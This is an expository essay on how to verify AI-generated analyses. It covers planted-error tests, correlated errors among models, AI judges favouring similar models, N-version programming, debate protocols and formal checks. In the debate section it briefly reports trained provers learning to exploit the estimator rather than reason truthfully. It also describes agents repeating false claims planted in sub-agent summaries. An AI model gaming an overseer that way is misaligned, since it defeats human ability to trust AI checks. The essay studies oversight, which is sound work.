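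A test with planted errors also needs a reliable answer key. Mahmud found that six of the original 120 "buggy" designs worked and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the bugs that the models had apparently missed. The summarizer must also report the right error. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74% of the flawed designs as buggy but correctly explained the bug in only 41%. In the engineer's test, a summary that flags a sound calculation on page 90 shouldn't get credit for catching the wrong sign on page 212.

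A test with planted errors should also include sound analyses, and each analysis should be run several times. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026), an AI reviewer found nearly all the defects that researchers had planted in small diagrams of arguments. It also objected to 11 of 112 correct diagrams, and for 6.2% its verdict changed when the researchers made the same request three times.

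If planted errors are easier to find than natural ones, they are better for rejecting a summarizer than for approving one. A summarizer that misses ten of 34 planted errors probably misses at least as large a share of natural ones, so the engineer can rule it out after 68 hours. One that finds all 34 may be worth the longer test.

### What makes a test result out of date

A test result applies only to the summarizer, kind of output and producer that were tested. If the supplier replaces the model, the engineer no longer has a tested summarizer, even if the product keeps its name. She can't assume that a newer or larger model is better, though it may well be. In Mahmud's comparison, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 11.4% of correct designs, while Claude Haiku 5.5, from a line of smaller models, rejected 1.8%.

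Changing a summarizer's instructions can matter as much as changing its model. Mahmud first asked the models for a verdict followed by a reason. When told instead to trace the logic step by step and give the reason first, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 improved from 70% to 86% accuracy. Asking three models for the reason first, without telling them to trace the logic, raised accuracy by an average of eight points. Rearranging a summary template to make it easier to read could therefore also change how many errors the summarizer catches.

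A summarizer also needs a new test for each new kind of output. An engineer who tested hers only on office buildings knows little about how it handles bridges. In Rahman and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5's false-alarm rate was five times as high on software runs as on biology runs.

The producer can change too, and the engineer may welcome that. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems and judge one another's answers. As a judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. In all three subjects, wrong answers from strong models were generally harder for nearly every judge to detect. The weaker models often contradicted themselves, while the stronger ones tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

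A better producer can therefore make a clean summary less trustworthy. Suppose a new producer makes decisive errors in 5% of analyses instead of 10%, but the summarizer's catch rate falls from 68% to 17%. The residual risk then rises from 3.6% to 4.4%. These catch rates come from older models and short problems with known answers, and the two producers were far apart in ability, so a real upgrade would probably have a smaller effect. Still, the reader can't assume that a more accurate producer has lowered the residual risk.

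Changes to the summarizer also affect whether testing it saves time overall. If the supplier replaces the summarizer every six months, the company must run more than about 310 analyses in each six-month period for a full audit to save more time than it takes. Any analyses the company accepts before it finishes testing the new summarizer depend on an untested one.

### What happens when trust is misplaced

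A test result influences how much checking the engineer does afterwards. Lijo's preprint models this choice. A worker receives a draft that contains a defect with probability q and decides how many minutes to spend looking for it. If there is a defect, finding it takes κ minutes on average, and the chance that the worker still hasn't found it after V minutes is e<sup>−V/κ</sup>. Repairing a defect takes R minutes, while missing one wastes c minutes later.

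After V minutes, the probability that the draft contains a defect the worker hasn't found is qe<sup>−V/κ</sup>. Another minute of checking finds it with a probability of about 1/κ times that amount and saves c − R minutes if it does. The worker should stop when the expected saving from another minute has fallen to one minute. This gives

V = κ ln(q/q₀), where q₀ = κ/(c − R)

Checking a draft isn't worthwhile if q is below q₀. In Lijo's example, finding a defect takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it wastes 600, so q₀ is about 0.85%. A worker should check for about 18 minutes if 30% of drafts are defective and about six minutes if 3% are. Because checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate, each tenfold reduction in errors saves 11.5 minutes of checking, as long as checking remains worthwhile.

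In this model, a more accurate producer saves time without making the finished work more reliable. A well-informed worker always stops checking when the chance of a remaining defect has fallen to q₀, so 0.85% of drafts go out with a defect whether the producer's error rate is 30% or 3%. The finished work becomes more reliable only when the producer's error rate falls below q₀ and the worker no longer checks drafts.

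The engineer's 20-hour review finds 80% of errors, which implies an average of about 12 hours to find one and a q₀ of about 1.2%. If the summarizer catches 90% of errors, the risk remaining after a clean summary is also about 1.2%, so reading further would not be worth her time. If it catches only 30%, the remaining risk is 7.6% and, under the model, a full review is worthwhile.

Suppose a worker believes that 3% of drafts are defective when the true figure is 30%. The worker checks for six minutes instead of 18, and 8.5% of drafts go out with a defect instead of 0.85%. This saves about 12 minutes of work per draft, but the average total loss rises by 33.5 minutes once the escaped errors are included. These figures depend on how quickly checking is assumed to find defects, but Lijo proves that under any such assumption, too much trust can't lengthen the work or reduce the number of escaped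 errors.

Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. It received short briefs, each with nine financial figures for three companies and at most one planted error. The reviewer could look up the underlying figures line by line, and checking a whole brief took nine lookups. It was told that each lookup took three minutes and that each missed error would waste ten hours, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

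When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, its average number of lookups grew with the logarithm of that rate, but in 96% of individual reviews it checked either nothing or everything. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three quarters of reviews, and at 10% or more, it checked every line in all of them.

In another condition, Lijo told the reviewer that 3% of drafts were wrong when the true rate was 30%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. When it knew the true rate, it checked every draft at least partly and no errors got through. The false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added an average of 135 minutes of later damage. The reviewer corrected the figure whenever it looked at a line that exposed the error, so errors got through only because it didn't look at those lines.

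A warning made little difference. In a third condition, Lijo told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing. It missed errors in 17.5% of the briefs.

Lijo, an independent researcher, prepared the preprint with substantial help from Claude. The experiment tested a single AI reviewer that had the costs written into its instructions and only planted errors to find, so it isn't direct evidence about how people behave. But an engineer whose test used errors that were too easy faces the same danger. If the test leads her to believe the risk is a tenth of what it is, she has good reason to stop looking, even if she is neither lazy nor careless.

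### What checks the checker

The engineer could reduce the work of the test by having another AI system do the 299 reviews. If that system can detect every error and finds none, she can claim a residual risk below 1%. If it can detect only 30% of errors, the same result supports only a claim of below about 3.3%. To know which claim she can make, she has to measure how well the second system detects errors, and if she gives that job to a third system, she has to measure how reliable that one is too.

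*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that this regress is a problem however few steps it has, because even a short chain of checkers ends with one that nobody has shown to be adequate. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from mathematical results showing that no procedure can decide certain questions for every possible system. Those results, like Wentworth's halting example, matter little to the engineer, who needs only an estimate of how often one summarizer misses errors in one kind of document.

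The more practical danger is that an extra layer of AI checking looks like extra evidence. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that having AI verify AI can increase the apparent amount of verification while errors also increase, because the checker may fail in the same ways as the system it checks. In a case from *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 AI agents unanimously agreed that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a particular security flaw, including some agents assigned to argue against such claims. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

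Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured what happens when one AI system depends on another's summary. They asked agents to summarize three named documents. For each document, an agent could call a *sub-agent*, a second AI system that does part of the job, and get back a five-sentence summary without the source text. The researchers had replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one. For example, in the summary of a famous paper that introduced an AI design based on a technique called attention, they replaced attention with convolution, a different technique.

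Across 14 models, the agents repeated the false claim 40.1% of the time, with individual models ranging from 22.5% to 61.4%. Even when a model had described a document correctly without help, it repeated the false claim 26.8% of the time. Agents resisted errors better when they probably knew the material, repeating 24% of the false claims about well-known older papers but 55% of those about papers published after their training. A new safety analysis is also unfamiliar to every model, so the 55% figure is probably the better guide for the engineer.

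In a harder version, seven models answered multiple-choice questions about long texts using a sub-agent's report of eight to ten sentences. With accurate reports, they were right 99.2% of the time. When the researchers changed one decisive sentence, the models gave the answer that the altered sentence supported 94.7% of the time. Even on questions they had answered correctly without a report, they switched to the wrong answer 91.9% of the time. Without a report, they were right only 40.3% of the time, so they usually had good reason to rely on it, but they added almost no protection against an error in it.

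In the document task, telling agents to verify conflicting information reduced the share of false claims they repeated only slightly, from 39.0% to 35.2% across six models. Telling them to compare the summary with what they already knew reduced it to 29.3%, but their accuracy with correct summaries fell from 68.1% to 63.7%. The agents couldn't read the documents, and asking the sub-agent again returned the same text, so they had no way to verify anything independently. A system that checks the engineer's summarizer should therefore read the full analysis, not just the summary.

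The regress ends when the engineer can compare a checker's verdict with something that doesn't depend on another AI's judgement. The easiest option is a set of known answers, such as planted errors or old analyses whose faults have since been found. In Lijo's study, a program could compare every figure with official company filings. The program found no natural errors in 140 drafts, which is enough to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.1% were wrong if the drafts count as independent. But they covered only 20 sets of filings, so the true limit is less certain. Few safety analyses have an official list of correct results, and the errors already found in old analyses are probably the easier ones to find.

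Human audits work on natural errors without an answer key, but each takes 20 hours, and the result depends on how many of the errors people find. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) states its guarantees in terms of two rates: how often a check would pass a false claim, and how often a person carries out the check incorrectly. In the engineer's example, the assumption that reviewers find 80% of errors combines these rates. Somebody has to measure that percentage, perhaps by planting errors for the reviewers as well. A rough figure may be enough. If she knows only that reviewers find at least half of the errors that escape the summarizer, 299 reviews that find no errors still show that the residual risk is below 2%.

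Formal checkers are programs that test work against exact rules. They run almost instantly, but someone has to write the rules, and the checkers miss any error that doesn't break one.

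## More than one summarizer

Testing a summarizer takes a lot of human time, whereas getting another AI reading takes almost none. The engineer could have several systems summarize the same analysis, then follow up on every decisive error that any of them reports. An error then escapes only if all of them miss it. Suppose each catches just 30% of decisive errors and their misses are independent, meaning that when one misses an error, the others are no more or less likely to miss it. The chance that k summarizers all miss an error is 0.7<sup>k</sup>, which is 34% for three and 3% for ten. Ten such summarizers would together catch 97% of decisive errors, well above the 80% that a full review finds.

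Adding summarizers also increases false alarms. If each summarizer wrongly reports an error in 5% of sound analyses, the chance that at least one of ten does so is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. In the example, this is acceptable because a false alarm takes her two hours to check, while a missed error wastes 1,000. Reading ten summaries takes five hours, following up the alarms takes about one, and missed errors waste about three on average. The total is about nine hours per analysis, compared with 40 for full review.

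She could reduce false alarms by acting only when at least two of the ten report an error. The false-alarm rate would fall to 9%, but the catch rate would fall to 85% and the total would rise to about 20 hours. A majority vote (six or more of the ten) would catch a given error only 5% of the time, because voting helps only when each voter is right more often than wrong.

If she has another AI merge the ten summaries to save reading time, the merged summary can be no more reliable than that AI. If it passes on 80% of the reported errors, the combined catch rate would fall from 97% to 78%.

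### Errors that no summarizer sees

The calculation assumes that summarizers miss errors independently, which is false if they have a *shared blind spot*, a kind of error that they all miss. Suppose 20% of decisive errors are invisible to every summarizer. If each still catches 30% of all decisive errors, it must catch 37.5% of the visible ones. The chance that k summarizers all miss a decisive error is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.625<sup>k</sup>, which is 21% for ten summarizers and never falls below 20%.

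| Summarizers | Errors missed if misses are independent | Errors missed with a 20% blind spot | Sound analyses with a false alarm | Average hours per analysis, independent | Average hours per analysis, blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 5% | 71 | 71 |
| 3 | 34% | 40% | 14% | 36 | 41 |
| 10 | 3% | 21% | 40% | 9 | 27 |
| 30 | under 0.1% | 20% | 79% | 18 | 38 |

Even with the blind spot, ten summarizers waste less time than the 40 hours of full review, and they would until the blind spot covered about a third of all decisive errors. But as with a single summarizer, the engineer's records of confirmed errors don't show how many go undetected. The records would look the same if there were no blind spot, the producer made a decisive error in 8% of analyses instead of 10%, and each summarizer caught 37.5% of those errors.

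### Twenty-seven separate programs

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of another program that had already undergone several million tests.

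The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and only four failed on more than 0.1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. That is about ten times the 126 shared failures that their individual failure rates would predict if they failed independently.

Some of the shared mistakes came from parts of the problem that were easy to get wrong. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. All the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed affected programs from both universities, so having different teachers and classmates had not prevented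 them. The most experienced real-time programmer's version also contained several of these faults.

A second program was still very useful. The published counts imply that an average pair of programs failed together on about 13 of the million tests, while the average program failed on about 700. Comparing two programs would have exposed all but about one in 50 of a typical program's failures. But if failures had been independent, an average pair would have failed together less than once in a million tests, so anyone who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated the benefit.

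Supporters of N-version programming criticized the study. Knight and Leveson responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, in which they accused some of the critics of misdescribing it. The experiment covered only one fairly small program, and they did not conclude that the method never works. It may be impossible to settle by testing whether the method works at very high levels of reliability. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently at those levels.

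### How often language models make the same mistakes

Language models may be less independent than those students, since many of them learn from similar data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers in two public collections of multiple-choice results. One covered 71 models and about 14,000 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. In the other collection, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

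Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but choosing models from different companies does not guarantee that their errors will be independent. More accurate models had more errors in common even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

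These figures measure whether two models make the same mistake once both are wrong. The engineer also needs to know how often both are wrong at once. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that takes both into account:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. The score is therefore zero for models that agree no more than chance would predict. Across 130 models, more accurate models had higher similarity scores, even when the researchers compared only models from different developers.

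Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B 67%, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%. The engineer therefore has reason to choose summarizers that differ from the producer as well as from each other. The study shows only a correlation, though, and it measured similarity on multiple-choice questions rather than long documents.

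More recent evidence comes from models acting as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. They measured how strongly the judges' errors were correlated, from zero for independent errors to one for judges that always err on the same cases. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ, their combined votes carry about as much evidence as

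n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The researchers used five fairly small models with two styles of instructions each, which gave them ten judges. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors were correlated at 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be, so when one was wrong, another was also wrong roughly 60% of the time. The three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than one of them alone. On a second collection, about the safety of responses, the majority was right 68% of the time, slightly less than the judges' average of 71%.

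A second good summarizer helps far less if it is similar to the first than if their misses are independent. If two summarizers each miss 10% of decisive errors, they would both miss the same 1% of errors if their misses were independent, but about 6% if their misses had a correlation of 0.56.

Some of the measured correlation may come from wrong labels, because three judges that all answer correctly will all appear wrong if the label is wrong. Randomly changing up to 10% of the labels made little difference to the result for the ten weaker judges. But for judges that are right 92% of the time, a few wrong labels could account for a large share of the apparent errors.

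Hossain and colleagues also found that strong models shared few errors with weak ones, so adding five weak judges to six strong ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. For an engineer who follows up every alarm, a weaker summarizer that flags different things may be more useful than another strong one. It might also raise more false alarms, and she would need to check that it catches decisive errors the strong ones miss.

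Even using a different kind of system may not remove the overlap in errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of AI judge. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when set to put more effort into their judgements. The researchers could not determine the cause. Possible causes include shared training and unstated conventions in the grading rules, which every judge might misread in the same way.

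### Doing the work twice

Knight and Leveson's experiment duplicated the work itself. The engineer could do the same by asking two producers for separate safety analyses, preferably using different methods. If one finds that the structure can carry the load and the other finds that it can't, at least one is wrong. She learns this by comparing the two results, without relying on a summarizer to find the wrong sign on page 212.

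Engineers used this method in the 1980s. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the flaps and slats on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Swedish State Railways had two programs for its signals around Gothenburg and switched the lights to red when the programs disagreed. In both cases, it was enough to know that something was wrong, because the safe response was the same whichever program had failed.

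Writing the same program twice used to be too expensive for most projects. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), AI has made programs so much cheaper to write that people are again experimenting with many implementations of one specification.

If two producers each make a decisive error in 10% of their analyses, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 1% of the time. They will disagree in nearly one case in five, and the engineer will then have to find out which is wrong. But if both use the same soil survey, and 2.5% of such surveys give the wrong soil type, about 2.5% of the pairs of analyses that agree will be wrong, however careful the producers are otherwise. Adding more producers who use the same survey won't lower that figure.

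Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers look for ways duplicate parts could all fail together and change the design to prevent such failures, rather than relying on chance to make the parts different. Similarly, the engineer could have one producer work from a second soil survey. This works only for assumptions she thinks to vary, and two analyses that both omit earthquakes will still agree.

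The results must also be easy to compare. Two correct programs can round numbers differently, and in an earlier experiment such differences had looked like failures, so Knight and Leveson gave all their programmers the same function for comparing numbers. Two analyses of a beam's strength can produce the same number, but two good literature reviews may weigh the evidence differently and reach different conclusions. If the engineer needs an AI to decide whether two long reports agree, she depends on a summarizer again.

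### Many papers with the same error

An error in one paper matters little to a summary of a literature if most of the other papers are right. Kuhle models what happens when many papers copy their answer to a yes-or-no question from the same AI. Each of the other papers independently gives the right answer with probability q, and the summary reports the majority view.

Let x be the share of papers that repeat the AI's answer. If the AI is wrong, only the independent papers can be right, so the share of correct papers is (1 − x)q. The summary remains correct as long as this is more than half, which requires

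x < 1 − 1/(2q)

If independent papers are right 80% of the time, a summary of the majority view becomes wrong once more than 37.5% of all papers are copies of the same wrong answer. Among 1,000 papers, 300 copies leave 700 independent papers, of which about 560 are right, so the summary is correct. With 400 copies, only about 480 papers are right, so the summary is wrong. Ten summarizers that accurately reported the majority would then all repeat the same error, and their agreement would add no evidence.

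AI reviewers can lower the threshold further. Suppose every paper must pass an AI reviewer that accepts all papers that agree with its own answer but only a share v of the others. The threshold becomes 1 − 1/(q(1 + v)). If v is one half, it falls from 37.5% to about 17%. If v is less than one quarter, the summary repeats the AI's answer even if no paper was written with AI, because the reviewer has rejected most of the papers that could have corrected it.

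Kuhle's remedy is to let summaries draw on preprints, papers that have not been reviewed. This restores the original threshold but can't raise it. To stay correct beyond that threshold, the summarizer would have to identify papers that copied the AI and give them less weight.

The sharp threshold results from the model's assumptions. Real questions often have more than two answers, and real summaries don't just count papers. Independent researchers share methods and data, so their errors may be correlated too, which would make the summary less reliable than the model predicts. A summarizer that leans towards its own answer would also go wrong with a smaller share of copied papers.

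### One summarizer to attack and one to defend

The engineer could give two systems opposite tasks instead of adding more summarizers with the same task. One system earns a reward for finding flaws in the analysis, and the other for defending it. This gives the critic an incentive to report the flaws it detects, and the defender can rebut false alarms before the engineer spends two hours on them.

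Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a large code change. The critic claims that a function gives a wrong result for a certain input. The defender traces the calculation and cites a software library's documentation. The critic replies that the software uses a different version of that library. A person can quickly check the version without understanding the rest of the change.

This fails if the critic can tell that there is a flaw but can't locate it. Barnes and Christiano described this as the problem of obfuscated arguments. Prover-estimator debate tries to solve it with a critic who only has to judge how likely claims are to be true. The defender is called the *prover*, Alice, and the critic is called the *estimator*, Bob.

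1. Alice splits her main claim into a few smaller claims that together support it.
2. Bob gives a probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. Alice picks one of them and predicts whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. That claim becomes the new main claim, and Alice splits it in turn.
5. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim directly.

In each round, Alice wins points if Bob's new probabilities contradict his earlier one in the direction she predicted, and loses points if they don't. In the last round, she wins points if the person's judgement shows that Bob was wrong in that direction. The points at stake more than double each round, so an honest Alice who finally exposes a false estimate gains more than she lost in earlier rounds.

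Suppose Alice splits the safety analysis into ten parts, one of which is wrong, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being right. The part Alice picks is probably sound, so his estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she splits that part into ten again, he is off by about one point, so she gains almost nothing from an error she can't locate. If Bob treats the ten original parts as independent, he gives the whole analysis only a 35% chance of being right. His doubt is well founded, but he can't say which page is wrong, so the engineer would still need to find the error herself.

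Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find suitable probabilities without much more computing power than Alice. Their upper limit on his computation roughly quadruples with each extra claim per round, so she can present only a few at a time. The guarantee also applies to average results over many questions, and the rules are meant for training AI systems, so they don't certify any single analysis.

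An honest Alice is sure of winning only if she knows the answer to every smaller claim and her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't change the conclusion much. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary of the work for other researchers, Barnes noted that the stability requirement excludes proofs in which every step must be correct. Bob can still defeat a false proof of this kind, but he may also defeat a true one, so the engineer would get a high rate of false alarms on work where one wrong step ruins the result.

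Alice can make an argument stable by giving enough independent evidence for each claim. But the protocol doesn't check whether the evidence is independent, so six calculations that all use the same soil survey could count as six independent pieces of evidence. Debate can therefore fail for the same reason as ten summarizers with a shared blind spot.

Bob must also know what Alice knows. Irving explained in the same discussion that if Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to use arguments Bob can't defend against. The researchers therefore assume two similar systems, such as two copies of one model. But copies share their blind spots, and if neither has thought of earthquakes, Bob has no reason to lower his estimates. The engineer wants different summarizers so that one may notice what another misses, but this kind of debate needs similar ones.

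The person who judges the last claim can also make systematic errors. Irving acknowledged that systematic human bias could make the result unsafe even if the debate worked as intended. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out how debate might help show that an AI system is safe, includes good human input among its assumptions.

It is also unclear whether AI systems would learn to debate honestly under these rules. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two copies of a small Llama model on questions about long texts, with larger AI models in place of the human judge. Training did not produce truthful reasoning. Either the prover learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator, or the debates stopped producing useful information. Guan and Hou argue that the models' small size does not fully explain the failure. But they trained only one-billion-parameter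 models, which sometimes failed to state a valid probability before training. The result is therefore weak evidence about stronger systems.

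## Structure that makes errors easier to find

The producer could structure the engineer's 400-page analysis so that a small check covers all of it, whereas adding summarizers or having two argue with each other leaves the analysis unchanged. Some structures only divide the work into pieces short enough for a person to read, while others come with a mathematical guarantee that a quick check will expose an error wherever it is.

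### A tree of summaries

When Wu and colleagues trained a model to summarize novels in 2021, it could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, but its training books averaged more than 100,000 words. So a program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarized each passage, combined those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. This usually took three rounds. The result is a tree, with the text of the book at the bottom and the final summary at the top.

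People judged one summary at a time. At the bottom of the tree, they compared it with a passage from the book. Higher up, they compared it only with the summaries the model had combined to write it. Reading a whole book and summarizing it took more than 13 hours, over 50 times as long as judging one summary.

Suppose the engineer receives her analysis as a tree like this one. If the summary of page 212 doesn't mention the wrong sign on that page, every summary above it can accurately describe the summaries below it and still omit the error. She could check all the upper levels and find them faithful without learning anything more about page 212. To find the error, she would have to compare the lowest summary with the page itself, and nothing higher up gives her a reason to pick that page.

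Comparing every bottom summary with its passage would find more errors, but it would save no time. In the book project, people took about two and a half minutes to read a passage and another minute and a half to compare two summaries of it. At that rate, 200 passages take about 13 hours, slightly longer than the 12 hours people needed to read a book. Even an error the model flags may be missing from the final summary. If each of three rounds of combining has a 90% chance of keeping the remark about page 212, the remark appears in the final summary only 73% of the time.

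Splitting the text into sections also hides errors that depend on two distant passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. A model given only that passage reported a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance. In the engineer's tree, no lowest-level summary covers both the load on page 212 and the total on page 310 that contradicts it.

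The method produced believable summaries of whole books, but few good ones. Wu and colleagues tested it on 40 popular books from 2020 and asked people who had read the books to rate the summaries out of seven. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a six, and over 15% got a five. On average, the model's summaries were significantly worse than summaries written by people, and they often left out important details. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than those from any single step, because errors from every level accumulated.

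The main technical reason for the tree has since disappeared, because many current models can take in a whole novel at once. A summarizer can compare page 212 with page 310 directly, though it may still overlook the conflict. Developers still divide records that are too long for one reading, as Deng and colleagues did with agent runs. A tree also lets a reviewer who doubts a sentence in the final summary trace it to the passage behind it, but she can't use this method to find what the summary left out.

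### Checking a calculation without repeating it

For some calculations, a short check covers every part of the result. One example is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. If two matrices each have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, their product has a million entries. The standard method needs 1,000 multiplications for each entry, or a billion in all. An AI system might supply this product with one entry wrong.

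In 1977, the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check whether a matrix C is the product of two matrices A and B without recomputing the product.

1. Write a list r of 1,000 numbers, tossing a coin to make each one 0 or 1.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Compare the two final lists. If they differ, C is wrong.

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes at most a million multiplications. One test therefore takes at most three million, and 20 tests take 60 million, or 6% of the work of the standard method.

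A correct product always passes, because A(Br) equals (AB)r. A wrong one tends to fail, as a small example shows. If A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose C has 51 in place of 50. With r = (0, 1), the two final lists are (22, 50) and (22, 51), so the test catches the error. With r = (1, 0), both lists are (19, 43), so the test misses it. The test catches this error whenever the coin for the second column gives a 1, which happens half the time.

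If a row contains several wrong entries, their effects might cancel out. But once every coin except the one for a given wrong entry has landed, changing that last coin from 0 to 1 changes the total effect, so at most one of its two results can make the errors cancel. Each test therefore misses a wrong product with probability at most one half, and 20 tests all miss it with probability at most 1/2<sup>20</sup>, or less than one in a million.

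With the same 60 million multiplications, the engineer could recompute 60,000 entries chosen at random, but would have only a 6% chance of including the wrong one. Freivalds' check does much better because multiplying C by r uses every column, so a wrong entry anywhere can change the result. She doesn't need to know how often the producer makes errors or whether it is trying to deceive her, as long as she tosses the coins after receiving C. Because computers round most numbers, in practice she would have to ignore very small differences, so a very small error could pass.

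Structural engineers can use a similar check. Their software typically solves equations that relate the forces on a building to how far each part moves. For 10,000 equations, the textbook method takes about 333 billion multiplications, but checking the solution by substituting it back into them takes at most 100 million. This check would not catch a wrong sign in the load on page 212, because that load is one of the numbers in the equations. The solution would pass because it correctly solves the equations the software was given, even though those equations are wrong.

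### Proofs that need only a few random readings

In *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (1991), Babai, Fortnow, Levin and Szegedy showed how to quickly check any formal proof, meaning one in which every step follows a fixed rule that a computer can apply. The producer first rewrites the proof in a special form, and a checker then reads a few places in it at random. If the claim is false, the check will probably fail whatever the producer has written. Computer scientists now call a proof in this form a *probabilistically checkable proof*.

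The rewriting spreads each error over most of the text. It uses polynomials, which are formulas such as 3x² + 2x + 1. Suppose 100 numbers record the steps of a calculation. Exactly one polynomial whose highest power is at most 99 takes these values at x = 0, 1, 2, ..., 99. The producer replaces the 100 numbers with the polynomial's values at 10,007 points, keeping only the remainder of each value after dividing by the prime number 10,007. If one of the original numbers changes, the polynomial changes too. Two different such polynomials agree at no more than 99 points, so the two long lists differ in at least 9,908 of their 10,007 places. Checking one place at random would therefore tell them apart at least 99% of the time.

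The checker doesn't have a correct list to compare against, so the rewriting also turns the rules of proof into equations between polynomials. If one step breaks a rule, an equation fails at most of the points, and the checker tests the equations at a few random points. It also tests whether the numbers come from a polynomial, because otherwise the producer could write down any numbers that satisfy the equations.

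The number of places the checker reads grows far more slowly than the proof, as a power of log N for a proof of length N. In 1992, other researchers proved what became known as the PCP theorem, that a fixed number of readings is enough for a proof of any length. Repeating the readings makes the chance of accepting a false claim as small as the reviewer likes. Babai and colleagues imagined one reliable personal computer monitoring many supercomputers that run unreliable software, which is close to what a person overseeing AI systems would want.

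Each place in the rewritten proof depends on many of the original steps, so the rewriting in effect makes a fragile argument robust. Li and colleagues' finding that a checker has to examine at least 80% of a fragile argument doesn't apply to the rewritten proof, because it assumes that judging one part reveals nothing about the others.

The method starts from a complete formal proof, so it can't check a 400-page analysis in ordinary English. Someone also has to settle the exact claim, and the claim has to be encoded too, because a program that reads only a few places would otherwise miss a small change in it. Cryptographers have built practical systems on related ideas, and some blockchains use them to confirm large batches of transactions, but producing such a proof usually takes far more computing than the original calculation. Mathematicians rarely need such methods, because a computer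 can read a whole formal proof.

### Proof assistants

OpenAI released some of its mathematical proofs in Lean, the language of a *proof assistant*, a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks every step. A small part of the program, the *kernel*, does the final checking. An AI system can find a proof by any method, reliable or not, because the kernel rejects every invalid step. If one wrong sign breaks an argument in thousands of lines of AI-written Lean, the proof fails without anybody having to read it.

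Writing the proof of a major result in this form used to take people years, but AI has made it much faster. OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to solve a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and another 17 hours to formalize and verify the solution, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

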